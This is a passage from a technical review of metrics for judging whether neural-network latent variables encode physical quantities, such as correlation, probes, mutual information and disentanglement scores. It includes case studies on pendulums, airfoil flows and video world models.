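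Pearson correlation measures only linear agreement. If $a$ follows a standard normal distribution, the average of $a^4$ is 3 and the average of $a^6$ is 15, so the correlation between $a$ and $a^3$ is $3/\sqrt{15} \approx 0.77$. Spearman (rank) correlation compares only the order of the values, so it is 1 here because cubing preserves order. Spearman is the better choice when any increasing function of a quantity is acceptable. Both correlations are zero between $a$ and $a^2$, although $a^2$ determines $a$ except for its sign.

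Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, tested the common measures on codes built by formula, so that training could not affect the result. When two latent variables encoded each quantity as a sine and a cosine, as when a wheel's angle is stored as a point on a ring, the MCC was about 0.85. It fell to about 0.65 with ten latent variables per quantity, although neither code had lost any information. The MCC can also be far too high. Implementations that average only over the matched pairs gave 1.0 to a code that kept only one of ten independent quantities.

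### Linear probes

A linear probe predicts a quantity from all the latent variables together, as $\hat s = \beta_0 + \beta^\top z$. Its score is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_n (s_n - \hat s_n)^2}{\sum_n (s_n - \bar s)^2}$$

where $n$ runs over the observations and $\bar s$ is the average. The mixed code scores $R^2 = 1$ for both quantities. So would any other invertible affine transformation of $a$ and $b$, since the probe can undo it. A perfect $R^2$ therefore means that the code contains the quantity in a simple form, and leaves open whether any single latent variable equals it.

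For the code $(a^3, b)$, the probe's $R^2$ for $a$ is the squared correlation between $a$ and $a^3$, which is $9/15 = 0.6$. The mixed code therefore scores higher, even though $(a^3, b)$ has a separate variable for each quantity. For an angle $\theta$, it is better to have the probe predict $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$, because a ring-shaped code then gets a perfect score.

Tognaccini and colleagues adopt a threshold of 0.85 for a sufficient match from earlier work. At $R^2 = 0.85$, the probe's typical error is $\sqrt{0.15}$, or 39%, of the quantity's standard deviation. That may be accurate enough to call a trend physical, but not to replace a measurement.

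### Procrustes and affine errors

Instead of scoring quantities one by one, one can ask how closely the whole cloud of codes fits the cloud of physical values. Let $S$ be a table with one row per observation and one column per quantity, each scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, and let $Z$ be the table of codes with the averages subtracted. Two errors are common:

$$E_P = \min_{c,\;Q^\top Q = I}\frac{\|cZQ - S\|_F}{\|S\|_F}, \qquad E_A = \min_{A}\frac{\|ZA - S\|_F}{\|S\|_F}$$

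Here $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The Procrustes error $E_P$ allows a rotation or reflection $Q$ and one overall scale $c$. The affine error $E_A$ allows any matrix $A$, so it also allows for shear and unequal stretching, and it is never larger than $E_P$.

The affine error contains the same information as the linear probes. Finding the best $A$ amounts to fitting one linear regression per quantity. Each column of $S$ has variance 1, so quantity $j$ contributes a share $1 - R_j^2$ of its own variance to the squared error, and dividing by the total gives

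$$E_A^2 = 1 - \overline{R^2}$$

where the bar denotes the average over the quantities. Tognaccini and colleagues, who derive this relation, note that it is exact only for ordinary least squares on the full data set. It helps in reading the numbers, because the square root makes a good fit look bad. An affine error of 0.3 seems large but means that a linear map reproduces 91% of the variance.

The mixed code has $E_P = E_A = 0$, since it is a rotation and reflection of the physical plane. Now take the code $(a, b/10)$, in which each latent variable equals one quantity up to a constant factor. Its affine error is 0, but its Procrustes error is

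$$E_P = \sqrt{1 - \frac{(1+0.1)^2}{2\,(1+0.01)}} \approx 0.63$$

Procrustes ranks the code with evenly mixed variables far above the one with separate variables. It measures whether distances between codes match distances between physical states, which matters when comparing two flows by the distance between their codes. Scaling every latent variable to variance 1 beforehand removes the penalty for unequal stretching but not for shear.

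### Mutual information

Mutual information does not assume a linear relation. For two variables with joint density $p(x,y)$ it is

$$I(X;Y) = \iint p(x,y)\,\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}\;dx\,dy$$

in bits. For two jointly Gaussian variables with correlation $\rho$ this equals $-\tfrac12\log_2(1-\rho^2)$. In the mixed code $\rho^2 = \tfrac12$, so each latent variable shares 0.5 bit with each quantity. Any invertible change of either variable leaves the value the same, which is why cosmologists, as Gambhir and colleagues describe, use it to find out which latent variables encode known properties of dark matter halos without guessing the form of the relation.

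Because of this invariance, high mutual information is also not evidence of a simple relation. The values for single variables don't show what the variables determine jointly, either. In the mixed code, each latent variable shares only half a bit with $a$, yet the two together determine $a$ exactly, and the mutual information between $a$ and the pair is infinite.

With real data, the result depends on how the shared information is estimated. Zhang and colleagues estimate the densities by placing a small bell curve on every data point, and the width of those curves affects the answer. In *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), Locatello, Bauer and colleagues sort 10,000 values of each variable into 20 bins, so no estimate can exceed $\log_2 20 \approx 4.3$ bits. Equal-width bins work poorly for distorted variables. For example, rare large values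 of $a^3$ stretch its range so far that more than 80% of the values fall into one or two central bins. The estimated information shared by $a$ and $a^3$ is then less than half of the information in the binned $a$, even though each variable determines the other. Bins with equal counts avoid this.

Codes with nearly equal mutual information may still differ in form, as the results of Zhang and colleagues illustrate. On the double pendulum, the average mutual information was 1.39 for their code and 1.35 for the code from Chen and colleagues' method, with a spread of 0.10 between repetitions of Chen and colleagues' method. A short formula fitted to each code on the same data had an error of 0.007 for Zhang and colleagues' code and 0.26 for Chen and colleagues', so only the former has a usable description in terms of angles.

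### Disentanglement scores

A code is disentangled when each latent variable responds to only one underlying factor. To compute most disentanglement scores, researchers make a table of how strongly each latent variable is related to each known physical quantity, then summarize the table in one number.

The mutual information gap (MIG) uses mutual information for the table. For each of $K$ quantities it takes the latent variable with the highest value, $z_{j(k)}$, and subtracts the second-highest value:

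$$\text{MIG} = \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{H(s_k)}\Big(I(z_{j(k)};s_k) - \max_{j\neq j(k)} I(z_j;s_k)\Big)$$

The entropy $H(s_k)$ is the information in the binned quantity itself, so the best possible score is 1. For the mixed code, both values are 0.5 bit, so the gap and the MIG are 0.

The MIG can rise when a code loses information. If the encoder replaced $z_2$ with a constant, the gap would rise to 0.5 bit for both quantities. The entropy of 10,000 values drawn from a normal distribution and sorted into 20 equal-width bins is about 3.4 bits, so the MIG would rise from 0 to about 0.15, although neither quantity could then be recovered. The MIG also depends on the number of bins. A code rotated by 30 degrees instead of 45 has a gap of about 0.8 bit, which gives a MIG of about 0.23 with 20 bins and about 0.18 with 40, because finer bins raise the entropy but hardly change the gap.

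DCI, which stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, starts from a model that predicts each quantity from the code. The table entry $W_{ij}$ is the importance of latent variable $j$ for predicting quantity $i$, for instance the size of a regression coefficient. The disentanglement score is

$$D = \sum_j \rho_j\,(1 - H_j), \qquad \rho_j = \frac{\sum_i W_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}W_{ij}}$$

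where $H_j$ is the entropy of column $j$ after one scales the column to sum to 1, with the number of quantities as the base of the logarithm. If a latent variable matters for only one quantity, $H_j = 0$. In the mixed code all four coefficients have size $1/\sqrt2$, every column becomes $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, $H_j = 1$ and $D = 0$. Completeness applies the same calculation to the rows, and informativeness is the error of the predictions.

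MIG is high when each quantity is encoded in a single latent variable, while DCI disentanglement is high when each latent variable encodes a single quantity. The code $(a, a, b)$, which stores $a$ twice, has perfect DCI disentanglement, but its MIG is at most 0.5. *Towards an Improved Metric for Evaluating Disentangled Representations* (2024) groups SAP, another common score, with MIG. For continuous quantities, SAP uses the gap between the two highest squared correlations, so it detects only linear relations.

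The difference affects which network a researcher would choose. Locatello and colleagues compared two networks whose latent variables looked about equally well separated when they varied each one and inspected the decoded images. One had a MIG of 0.66 and a DCI disentanglement of 0.77, and the other had 0.33 and 0.94. They also used one score to choose training settings and compared these with random settings on the same data set. The chosen setting did at least as well in 81.9% of trials when judged by the same score, but in only 62.1% when judged by a different one. Part of the disagreement comes from the table rather than the summary. For one network, object color and size were the most entangled pair according to decision-tree importances, but viewing angle and wall color were according to mutual information. Locatello and colleagues recommend the DCI summary, ideally with both kinds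 of table.

DCI disentanglement can be misleadingly high when a code has more latent variables than there are quantities. Joshi and colleagues found that, for linearly mixed codes, it rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 latent variables per quantity to about 0.80 with ten, although the quantities were still mixed.

### Is the map one-to-one?

If the code and the list of quantities have the same length, one can test whether each determines the other, without asking for a linear relation. The test fits a smooth function from the quantities to the code and computes the determinant of its derivatives, the Jacobian determinant, at every data point. For two variables it is

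$$\det J = \frac{\partial z_1}{\partial a}\frac{\partial z_2}{\partial b} - \frac{\partial z_1}{\partial b}\frac{\partial z_2}{\partial a}$$

By the inverse function theorem, the map is one-to-one near any point where its Jacobian determinant is nonzero. Sonday and colleagues confirmed numerically that the determinant of the map between their two coordinates and the impurity count and roughness was nonzero throughout their data. Later work in the same tradition, such as *Nonlinear dimensionality reduction then and now* (2023), checks that the determinant has the same sign throughout the data set.

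The mixed code has determinant −1 everywhere, so it passes. The pendulum's energies rightly fail, because their determinant changes sign when the arm crosses the vertical or reverses direction. Mixing does not affect the result. For example, the pair $(\theta, \omega + c\sin\theta)$ has determinant 1 and passes, as $(\theta, \omega)$ does.

A determinant with the same sign everywhere does not guarantee that each code matches only one physical value, because a function can be one-to-one near every point and still repeat itself farther away (*Comparing analytic and data-driven approaches to parameter identifiability*). For example, the determinant of the ring-shaped pendulum code is always negative, but if $\theta$ is recorded as the total angle turned, without resetting after each revolution, angles 360 degrees apart have the same code. It also helps to look for pairs of observations with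 nearly equal codes and check that their physical values are nearly equal too.

The test can also reject a good code. For $(a^3, b)$, the determinant is $3a^2$, which is zero at $a = 0$ even though cubing is one-to-one. A determinant close to zero is therefore ambiguous when the function is fitted to noisy data.

### Two measures called AMSE

"Analytical mean squared error" (AMSE) has two definitions in work on the same pendulum videos. Zhang and colleagues use symbolic regression to search for a short formula that expresses a latent variable in terms of the known quantities, using only sines, additions, subtractions and multiplications. Their AMSE is the formula's mean squared error. *LyTimeT* (Yu, Su and colleagues, 2025), which extracts state variables from video with a transformer network, instead defines AMSE as the mean squared error of a linear probe that predicts the known quantities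 from the latent variables.

The two definitions can give very different values for the same code. The formula $a \cdot a \cdot a$ reproduces the latent variable $a^3$ exactly, so the AMSE of Zhang and colleagues is 0. The best linear prediction of $a$ from $a^3$ leaves 40% of the variance unexplained, so the AMSE of Yu and colleagues is 0.4. The latent variable $a^2$ also has an exact formula, but the sign of $a$ can't be recovered from it. A small symbolic error therefore means that the latent variable is a simple function of the quantities, but recovering the quantities from it may still be impossible. Neither definition divides by the variance, so both depend on scale. Recording an angle in degrees instead of radians multiplies the probe's squared error by about 3,300.

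Both groups report figures for the method of Chen and colleagues, with mutual information first and AMSE second:

| System | Zhang and colleagues | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction–diffusion | no known variables | 0.30, 0.342 |
| Circular motion | 0.30, 0.34 | 0.48, 0.347 |
| Single pendulum | 0.48, 0.34 | 1.35, 0.262 |
| Double pendulum | 1.35, 0.26 | 2.05, 0.203 |
| Elastic pendulum | 2.05, 0.20 | 2.05, 0.208 |

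The first four rows on the right match, almost to the last digit, what Zhang and colleagues reported for the next system down. The older figures were probably entered one row too high in the newer table. If so, they are errors of symbolic fits listed beside errors of linear probes. Yu and colleagues report an average AMSE of 0.024, against 0.027 for the method of Zhang and colleagues, but this difference is unreliable because it is smaller than the spread across data sets and the baseline is doubtful.

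### Controls

**Chance.** With few observations and many latent variables, some latent variable will match any quantity by luck. Joshi and colleagues scored random numbers that had nothing to do with the quantities. With half as many latent variables as samples, the MCC reached 0.83. They derive that for $m$ latent variables and $n$ samples the chance level grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln m}{n}}$$

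and advise against trusting the MCC when $m/n$ is above about 0.1. By this formula, 64 latent variables reach about 0.13 by chance with 500 samples and about 0.64 with 20, so the danger is greatest for expensive simulations with only a few dozen runs. Reporting the score of a random code next to that of the real one costs almost nothing.

**Held-out data.** A linear probe has the same problem when scored on the data used to fit it. Fitting $m$ random variables to $n$ observations gives an average $R^2$ of $m/(n-1)$, or 0.5 for 20 latent variables and 41 flow fields. Tognaccini and colleagues avoid this by cross-validation, predicting each observation with a probe fitted without it, and they also penalize large coefficients. Random splits are still too lenient for video, because the frame just before a held-out frame is nearly identical to it. Holding out whole trajectories or whole wing shapes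 is a stricter test.

Latent variables need to be selected and scored on separate data. LyTimeT ranks latent variables by how well they predict the true quantities and keeps the best ones. Scoring the selected variables on the same observations would inflate the final score.

**Untrained networks.** A probe may score highly even if training contributed nothing. Suppose the observations depend linearly on two quantities, $x = Ms + c$. Multiplying $x$ by almost any random matrix with two rows gives a code that is an invertible affine function of $s$, so a probe on it scores $R^2 = 1$. The thin airfoils of Tognaccini and colleagues fit this case because their pressure load is linear in angle of attack and camber. PCA also recovered the physical plane there, and the paper leaves comparisons with null models to future work. For nonlinear data, the matching control is the same encoder with its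 random starting weights. Training's contribution is the trained score minus the untrained score.

The more flexible the probe, the less its success reveals about how simply the code represents a quantity. A probe may also fail only because it was poorly trained, as Gambhir and colleagues point out. It helps to report scores for several probe sizes, starting with a linear probe, and to run the same probes on the raw observations.

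**Correlated quantities.** If $a$ and $b$ have correlation $\rho$, a code that contains only $a$ gives $R^2 = \rho^2$ for $b$, which is 0.81 when $\rho = 0.9$. Tognaccini and colleagues warn that part of their code's score for drag may come from drag's correlation with the angle of attack. One remedy is to predict $b$ from $a$ and then probe the code only for the part of $b$ that $a$ does not predict.

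Correlation between the physical quantities can also hide mixing. The same code, $(2a+b,\; a+2b)$, has an MCC of 0.89 when the quantities are independent and 0.99 when their correlation is 0.9. Joshi and colleagues prove that the MCC of a linearly mixed code tends to 1 as the correlation approaches ±1, except when the weights cancel. In the sum-and-difference code, for example, $z_2$ contains only the small difference between $a$ and $b$, and the MCC falls toward 0.5. *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (2025) raises the same objection to both $R^2$ and MCC for causally related quantities, which include most physical responses.

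A code can score low without having lost information if a physical law links the quantities it is scored against. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a resistor, whose resistance depends on its temperature and whose voltage is current times resistance. Only two of these four quantities can vary freely, so a code that holds temperature and current has lost no information. In their tests, probe-based scores accounted for the redundancy when one quantity depended on a single other, but not when it depended on two, as voltage does. When scoring a flow code against angle, speed, lift and drag, it therefore helps to count the independent quantities before treating a low score as evidence of lost information.

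When the true quantities are unknown, researchers can compute the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) between the codes from two training runs with different seeds. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) describes this approach for language models. It tests whether the codes are statistically identifiable up to order and scale. If every run returned the sum and difference of $a$ and $b$, the MCC between runs would be 1.0, but the MCC with the true quantities would be only 0.71.

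### Which measure answers which demand

The last three columns of the table show whether each measure can support the claims that a code contains a quantity, that one latent variable equals it, and that the model uses it. None of the measures runs the decoder, so none can show that the model uses a quantity. The mixed code consists of the sum and difference of $a$ and $b$, and the averages are over both quantities. The Procrustes error assumes latent variables of variance 1, and the MIG assumes bins with equal counts.

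| Measure | Mixed code | Code $(a^3, b)$ | Contains? | Equals? | Uses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored plot | diagonal bands | bands along the axes | yes, by eye | partly, by eye | no |
| MCC, Pearson | 0.71 | 0.89 | only if high | yes, up to scale and offset | no |
| MCC, rank | 0.69 | 1 | only if high | yes, up to an increasing or decreasing function | no |
| Linear probe, mean $R^2$ | 1 | 0.8 | yes, in linear form | no | no |
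| Affine error | 0 | 0.45 | yes, in linear form | no | no |
| Procrustes error | 0 | 0.46 | yes, with matching distances | no | no |
| Mutual information of $a$ with its best latent variable | 0.5 bit | no upper limit | yes, one variable at a time | no | no |
| MIG | 0 | 1 | partly | partly: each quantity in one variable | no |
| DCI disentanglement | 0 | 1 | no | partly: one quantity per variable | no |
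| Jacobian determinant | −1, passes | 0 at $a = 0$, fails | yes, locally | no | no |
| Symbolic-fit error | 0 | 0 | no | only if the formula is a multiple plus an offset | no |

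## Do physical quantities ever appear in a code without being asked for?

They do, at least in simple systems. Researchers can train a network without the true physical values, then use those values to check which quantities the code contains. A match is less surprising the more the data, the network and the training task already favored it.

### SciNet

Iten, Metger and colleagues reported early successes in *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks* (2020), first released as a preprint in 2018. The encoder of their network, SciNet, compresses an observation into a few latent variables. The decoder receives these variables and a question, and has to produce the answer, so the variables only need to hold the information that the questions require. For a damped pendulum, the observation is a list of 50 positions from the first five seconds, the question is a time between zero and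 ten seconds, and the answer is the position at that time.

Iten and colleagues tried four simulated systems and say they did not choose them based on whether the method worked. In the table, β is the weight of the divergence term, which they used to push the latent variables toward independence.

| System | Latent variables | β | What the code held | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damped pendulum | 3 | 0.001 | damping factor, spring constant, one unused variable | below 2% of the amplitude |
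| Collision of two particles | 1 | 0 | total angular momentum | below 4% of the rod's length |
| One or two qubits | 0 to 5, or 0 to 9 | 0.0001 | the quantum state, in no identified form | falls until there are 2 or 6 variables |
| Sun and Mars seen from Earth | 2 | 0.001 to 0.1 | mixtures of two angles around the Sun | below 0.4% of a full turn |

The pendulum gave the clearest match. One latent variable depended almost linearly on the damping factor $b$ and hardly at all on the spring constant $\kappa$, and a second depended almost linearly on $\kappa$ alone. Iten and colleagues say their results assume uncorrelated sampling, and they leave correlated parameters to future work.

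Independence alone cannot explain the match, because many mixtures of two independent parameters are also independent. The physics of the pendulum probably helped. With mass $m$ and frequency $\omega$, its position is

$$x(t) = A_0\,e^{-bt/2m}\cos\omega t$$

A slightly stiffer spring changes the position in proportion to $t\,e^{-bt/2m}\sin\omega t$, and slightly more damping changes it mainly in proportion to $t\,e^{-bt/2m}\cos\omega t$. Over ten seconds these two effects are nearly orthogonal, with an angle of about 98 degrees between them in the middle of both parameter ranges. Varying the spring constant $\kappa$ over its range changes the position three to four times as much as varying the damping $b$ over its own. According to the analysis by Rolínek and colleagues, a VAE's noise favors separate variables when effects are nearly orthogonal and differ in size. Iten and colleagues report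 only one penalty strength for the pendulum, so we can't tell how much the penalty contributed.

In the collision, a free particle hits another that rotates on a rod of length $r$. Both have mass $m$. If $\omega$ is now the angular velocity on the rod and $v_x$ the free particle's velocity across it, the total angular momentum is

$$J = m r^2 \omega - r m v_x$$

The question includes five positions of the free particle after the collision, which give its new velocity. Conservation of $J$ then gives the rotating particle's new angular velocity, so the answer depends on the incoming motion only through $J$. A single latent variable that answers every question must therefore match $J$ one-to-one. SciNet learned this quantity from noisy positions without being given the formula, but with this question and only one latent variable, no other quantity would have worked. An autoencoder that had to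 reconstruct both incoming paths would have needed the two velocities separately.

In the qubit experiment, SciNet found the right number of variables, but Iten and colleagues found those variables hard to interpret, partly because one parameter of a qubit is circular. A qubit is a quantum system with two basic states, and a pure state of $n$ qubits has $2\cdot 2^n - 2$ real parameters, which is 2 for one qubit and 6 for two. SciNet had to predict the outcome probabilities of one measurement from those of others, and its error fell until the code had 2 variables for one qubit or 6 for two. When the given measurements did not determine the state, the error stayed high for any number of latent variables. A scientist could take this as a sign that the data are incomplete.

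In its solar system experiment, SciNet received the directions of the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth and had to predict later ones. Its latent variables could change only by a constant amount at each weekly step. The direction of Mars from Earth cannot follow this rule, because Mars sometimes appears to move backward in the sky. The angles of Earth and Mars around the Sun can, because the simulation used circular orbits, and so can any weighted sum of the two. The learned variables were weighted sums of this kind, so the code contained the angles that Copernicus used, but neither variable equaled one of them. The rule would not select these angles if the orbits were elliptical, because the quantity that advances steadily on an elliptical orbit is the fraction of the orbital period that has passed.

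### Airfoils with exact formulas

Tognaccini and colleagues trained plain autoencoders to reconstruct airfoil flows without the questions, the independence penalty or the rule for time steps. They penalized only large encoder weights, then compared the codes with known physical parameters and responses. The table gives the range over four training runs from random starts. "Viscous" refers to simulations that include friction.

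| Flow | Quantities compared | Linear-probe $R^2$ | Procrustes error | Affine error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thin airfoil | angle of attack, camber | at least 0.9999 for both | 0.16–0.35 | 0.0001–0.003 |
| Joukowski airfoil | angle of attack, lift | 0.997–0.999, 0.999–1.000 | 0.10–0.16 | 0.03–0.05 |
| Viscous flow | angle of attack, drag | 0.88–0.94, 0.86–0.90 | 0.41–0.46 | 0.30–0.37 |
| Viscous flow | angle of attack, lift | 0.88–0.94, 0.77–0.84 | 0.68–0.74 | 0.35–0.44 |

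The thin-airfoil data were 55 pressure loads from linear theory, covering five camber lines (the curves that describe how far an airfoil bends) at 11 angles of attack. Each training run stretched and sheared the code differently, which explains the sizable Procrustes errors, but an affine map always turned it into the plane of angle and camber.

The loads are linear in angle and camber, which is why PCA recovers the same plane. Lift is also linear in both, so a linear probe for lift would score just as well, and the result gives no reason to prefer angle and camber over angle and lift. The experiment does show that the nonlinear networks learned a flat plane when they could have learned a curved surface. Tognaccini and colleagues report that every further training run that converged gave the same structure. This agreement between runs is close to what Nelson and colleagues call statistical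 identifiability.

#### The latent variable that followed the minimum pressure

A Joukowski airfoil is a wing shape whose frictionless flow has an exact formula. Tognaccini and colleagues computed the pressure field around a symmetric one at every whole degree of angle of attack from 0 to 90, then trained 100 autoencoders of different architectures, each with a single latent variable. After normalization, the median latent variable closely followed the lowest pressure in the flow. They stress that this pressure is a response of the flow, whereas one might have expected the latent variable to follow the angle of attack, the parameter that generated the data.

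Both quantities identify the flow equally well here because only one parameter varies. As Tognaccini and colleagues note, any steadily increasing function of that parameter would work for the decoder. The evidence for minimum pressure is therefore the shape of the curve against the angle of attack $\alpha$, and PCA's first component had the same shape.

The formula for the flow explains why. Velocity at each point is a weighted sum of $\cos\alpha$ and $\sin\alpha$. The pressure coefficient, which is the pressure relative to that of the oncoming stream, depends on the square of the speed and so has the form

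$$C_p(x,\alpha) = c_0(x) + c_1(x)\cos 2\alpha + c_2(x)\sin 2\alpha$$

So two fixed patterns and a constant one reproduce all 91 fields. At the leading edge of this airfoil, the expression becomes $1 - 171\sin^2\alpha$, and the strong suction there dominates the variance. A single variable that reduces squared error tends to follow that suction, and the minimum pressure lies in the same region. Tognaccini and colleagues likewise conclude that the physics is in the data and that compression preserves it. The consistency across 100 architectures is still useful, because reconstruction alone would have allowed very different curves.

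Tognaccini and colleagues then added the two velocity components to the data and allowed two latent variables. An affine map turned the curve traced by the codes into the curve of lift against angle of attack. For this symmetric airfoil, lift is proportional to $\sin\alpha$. A code consisting only of $\cos\alpha$ and $\sin\alpha$, the two functions that make up the velocity, would give a linear $R^2$ of 0.999 for the angle and 1 for lift, with an affine error of about 0.02. The trained networks did slightly worse, so the match is not evidence of structure beyond what a linear method could extract. They compared their codes with PCA only for the thin airfoil and the pressure-only data.

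### Stall and separated flow

The third data set is a better test because no simple formula describes it. It contains 124 simulations of turbulent flow around four symmetric airfoils, with thicknesses from 4% to 10% of their length and angles of attack from 0 to 30 degrees. Lift rises with the angle, drops sharply at stall, when the flow separates from the wing, and later recovers. With two latent variables, the codes from all four trainings showed these stages in order and placed the maximum lift of each airfoil at the right angle.

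The match is weaker than for the simple flows. Drag scored well, perhaps partly because it correlates with the angle, but thickness had an $R^2$ of only 0.13 to 0.29. Tognaccini and colleagues infer that the autoencoder organized its code more by the resulting flow than by the parameters that generated it.

The code could still contain thickness despite a low linear score. Suppose that raising the angle of attack moved the code along a semicircle of radius 1, and that a thicker airfoil moved it outward, so that its distance from the center had a standard deviation of 0.1. That distance would give the thickness exactly, but a linear probe would explain only about 4% of the variance in thickness. The plotted codes do form a separate curve for each airfoil. A nonlinear probe would directly test whether the code contains thickness. Since the data include the coordinates of the grid around each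 airfoil, one could also decode each code and measure the airfoil's thickness in the output.

### A separate variable for friction

For their last case, Tognaccini and colleagues used AESTAR, an autoencoder trained in stages. The data were 272 flows around four thicker airfoils, at 17 angles of attack and four Reynolds numbers: 100,000, 1 million, 5 million, and infinity, which stands for flow without friction. They first trained two latent variables on the frictionless flows alone. Then they trained three latent variables on all the flows, with an extra loss term that forced the first two to keep their earlier values but left the third, $V_3$, free.

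At zero angle of attack, it followed a power law with an $R^2$ of 0.997:

$$|V_3| = 8.04\,Re^{-0.2545}$$

This gives about 0.43 at the lowest Reynolds number and 0.16 at the highest finite one. Drag at zero angle also followed a power of $|V_3|$, with an exponent of 0.60. Friction drag followed a power of $|V_3|$ slightly more closely, with an exponent of 0.58.

They also changed $V_3$ and looked at the decoder's output, a test that can show whether a model uses a quantity. With $V_3 = 0$, the decoder produced a frictionless flow. With $V_3$ set to the value for a Reynolds number of 5 million, it changed the pressure on one of the airfoils by nearly the same amounts as a standard engineering program. This is the best evidence in the paper that a latent variable has a physical role.

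However, the variable did not acquire that role from reconstruction alone. The extra loss term made the first two variables of each viscous flow match those of the frictionless flow at the same angle of attack and thickness. Flows with the same angle and thickness differed only in Reynolds number, so $V_3$ had to encode it. The Reynolds number was not an input to the network, but the pairing of the simulations supplied much of the same information. $V_3$ also grows with the angle of attack and varies with thickness, much as drag does, so it is not simply a measure of Reynolds number.

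The exponent deserves little weight, because rescaling $V_3$ nonlinearly would change it and the fit covers only three finite Reynolds numbers. Combining the two power laws eliminates $V_3$ and gives friction drag proportional to about $Re^{-0.15}$. That relation does not depend on the choice of latent variable, but an engineer could obtain it from the simulations without a network.

In all these cases, at most two or three quantities generated the data, and the designers allowed about as many latent variables. A code that reconstructs the data well under those conditions has to contain those quantities in some form, so the informative result is that the form was often nearly linear. Tognaccini and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold for other systems or larger codes, and may depend on how one scales the data and weights the loss.

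### Video models

Large pretrained models are a harder test because their training data wasn't built around a short list of parameters. V-JEPA 2, a video encoder, learned from over a million hours of internet video to predict its own representation of hidden parts of a clip. VideoMAE-v2 learned to predict the hidden pixels instead. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) froze both models and trained probes on every layer.

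On simulated videos of a single moving ball, linear probes could read speed and the size of the acceleration from the earliest layers, but could read the direction of motion reliably only from about a third of the way through the network. At the same depth, probes began to distinguish physically possible videos from impossible ones, such as those where an object vanishes. In V-JEPA 2, their accuracy on this task rose from about 50% (chance) to between 85% and 95%.

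These quantities were spread across many dimensions rather than held in single variables. To count the dimensions involved, Joseph and colleagues trained a probe, removed the axis it used, and repeated this until a new probe could no longer recover the quantity. This took about 40 to 50 rounds for direction and about 20 for the possible-or-impossible judgment. Changing the encoded direction along one probe axis left the decoded direction more than 80 degrees from the target, while changing all the axes together brought it within half a degree. Because they measured the outcome with a decoder for direction, the experiment shows how widely the encoder spreads the information, but not that the model's own predictions would change to match.

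The two abilities also used different parts of the representation. Only 7% to 13% of the space for judging possibility overlapped with the space for direction, no more than for random spaces. Joseph and colleagues conclude that the models lack the kind of compact state variables that a physics engine reuses across tasks. The overlap was measured with linear probes at a given layer, so it is weaker evidence about what later layers compute from direction.

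#### Shortcuts and training targets

A probe may also succeed without reading the intended quantity. *V-JEPA-LM* (2026) gives linear-probe scores for four frozen encoders on tasks that compare a clip with its reversal, its half-speed copy or its mirror image.

| Task | V-JEPA | VideoMAE | ViCLIP | SigLIP (trained on still images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time direction | 80.8 | 65.1 | 56.9 | 65.3 |
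| Speed | 81.2 | 76.8 | 70.3 | 73.5 |
| Motion direction | 98.8 | 95.7 | 97.5 | 97.4 |

All four encoders score above 95 on motion direction, including one for still images, because the direction can be predicted from the object's position at the first time step. V-JEPA's advantage on time direction and speed is better evidence that it learned something about motion from training on video.

What a model can learn also depends on its training target. One still frame contains no velocity. *Frozen in a Frame* (2026) proves that training a JEPA-type network to predict the representation of a single next frame does not identify velocity, even if the predictions are accurate. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem with the pendulum by using pairs of frames.

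Liu (2026), in *Probing the Latent World*, tried a probe trained without labels. It sorts V-JEPA 2's representations into eight symbols, and Liu checked whether the symbols differed between kinds of action, such as archery and bowling. The mutual information between symbol and action was only 0.036 to 0.117 bits, whereas telling two equally common actions apart takes one bit. The most common symbol was the same for every action. Archery and bowling differed in that about one bowling video in ten received a second symbol. With at most ten videos per action, that is a single video, and a chi-squared test that counts each video once gives a p-value of about 0.3, far above the reported 0.0001.

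The actions also differ in background and scenery, so they are poor substitutes for a physical variable such as grip angle. Liu acknowledges this, and claims that the symbols correlate with the conditions without claiming that the encoder has any causal understanding.

### Does the model use what a probe finds?

Changing a representation and observing the effect can provide evidence beyond correlation. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) added the directions that linear probes had found in VideoMAE to the model's hidden layers. This raised or lowered the physical plausibility expressed in the model's representations. The researchers did not turn the altered representations back into video, so the effect on a visible scene is unknown.

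In *Physics Steering*, Fear, McCabe and colleagues (2025) studied Walrus, a model trained to predict the next state of many physical systems, from convection to chemical reactions. They averaged its internal activations over flows with vortices and over smooth flows, and used the difference as a "vortex" direction. Walrus outputs simulations, so they could see the effect of changing its activations. Adding the direction made vortices form in a smooth flow, and subtracting it removed them from a flow that had them. Directions for diffusion and for the speed of the simulation worked in a similar way.

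Fear and colleagues found that a direction extracted from one fluid also increased rotation in others. In a chemical system with no fluid, it turned moving spots into spirals. That suggests the direction represents a general pattern of rotation more than vorticity, which has no meaning in that system. They say it is unclear how physical the altered simulations are. When the starting flow was far from forming a vortex, it needed a strong push that badly distorted the pressure and velocity fields. Although the model learned the direction without labels, the researchers used labels to find it, because they chose the two groups of flows by a known physical difference.

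A model can also predict accurately without applying the underlying law. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions, and it predicted new orbits with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet and searched for a formula that described its predictions. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. None was Newton's law, and three did not include the distance from the star. The search found the correct law every time for a control model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

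Vafa and colleagues infer that the transformer relied on separate rules of thumb for different tasks. They also point out that when several descriptions of the state can be read from a network, a standard probe cannot show which one the network uses. Their test may be somewhat unfair to the transformer. The force on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass, but that mass hardly affects the planet's path around a much heavier star, so it is hard to infer from the positions. The control model received the mass directly. This could explain errors in the size of the force, but not why the distance is missing from three of the formulas, since the positions determine the distance.

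## How can a latent variable be interpreted when the answer is not known in advance?

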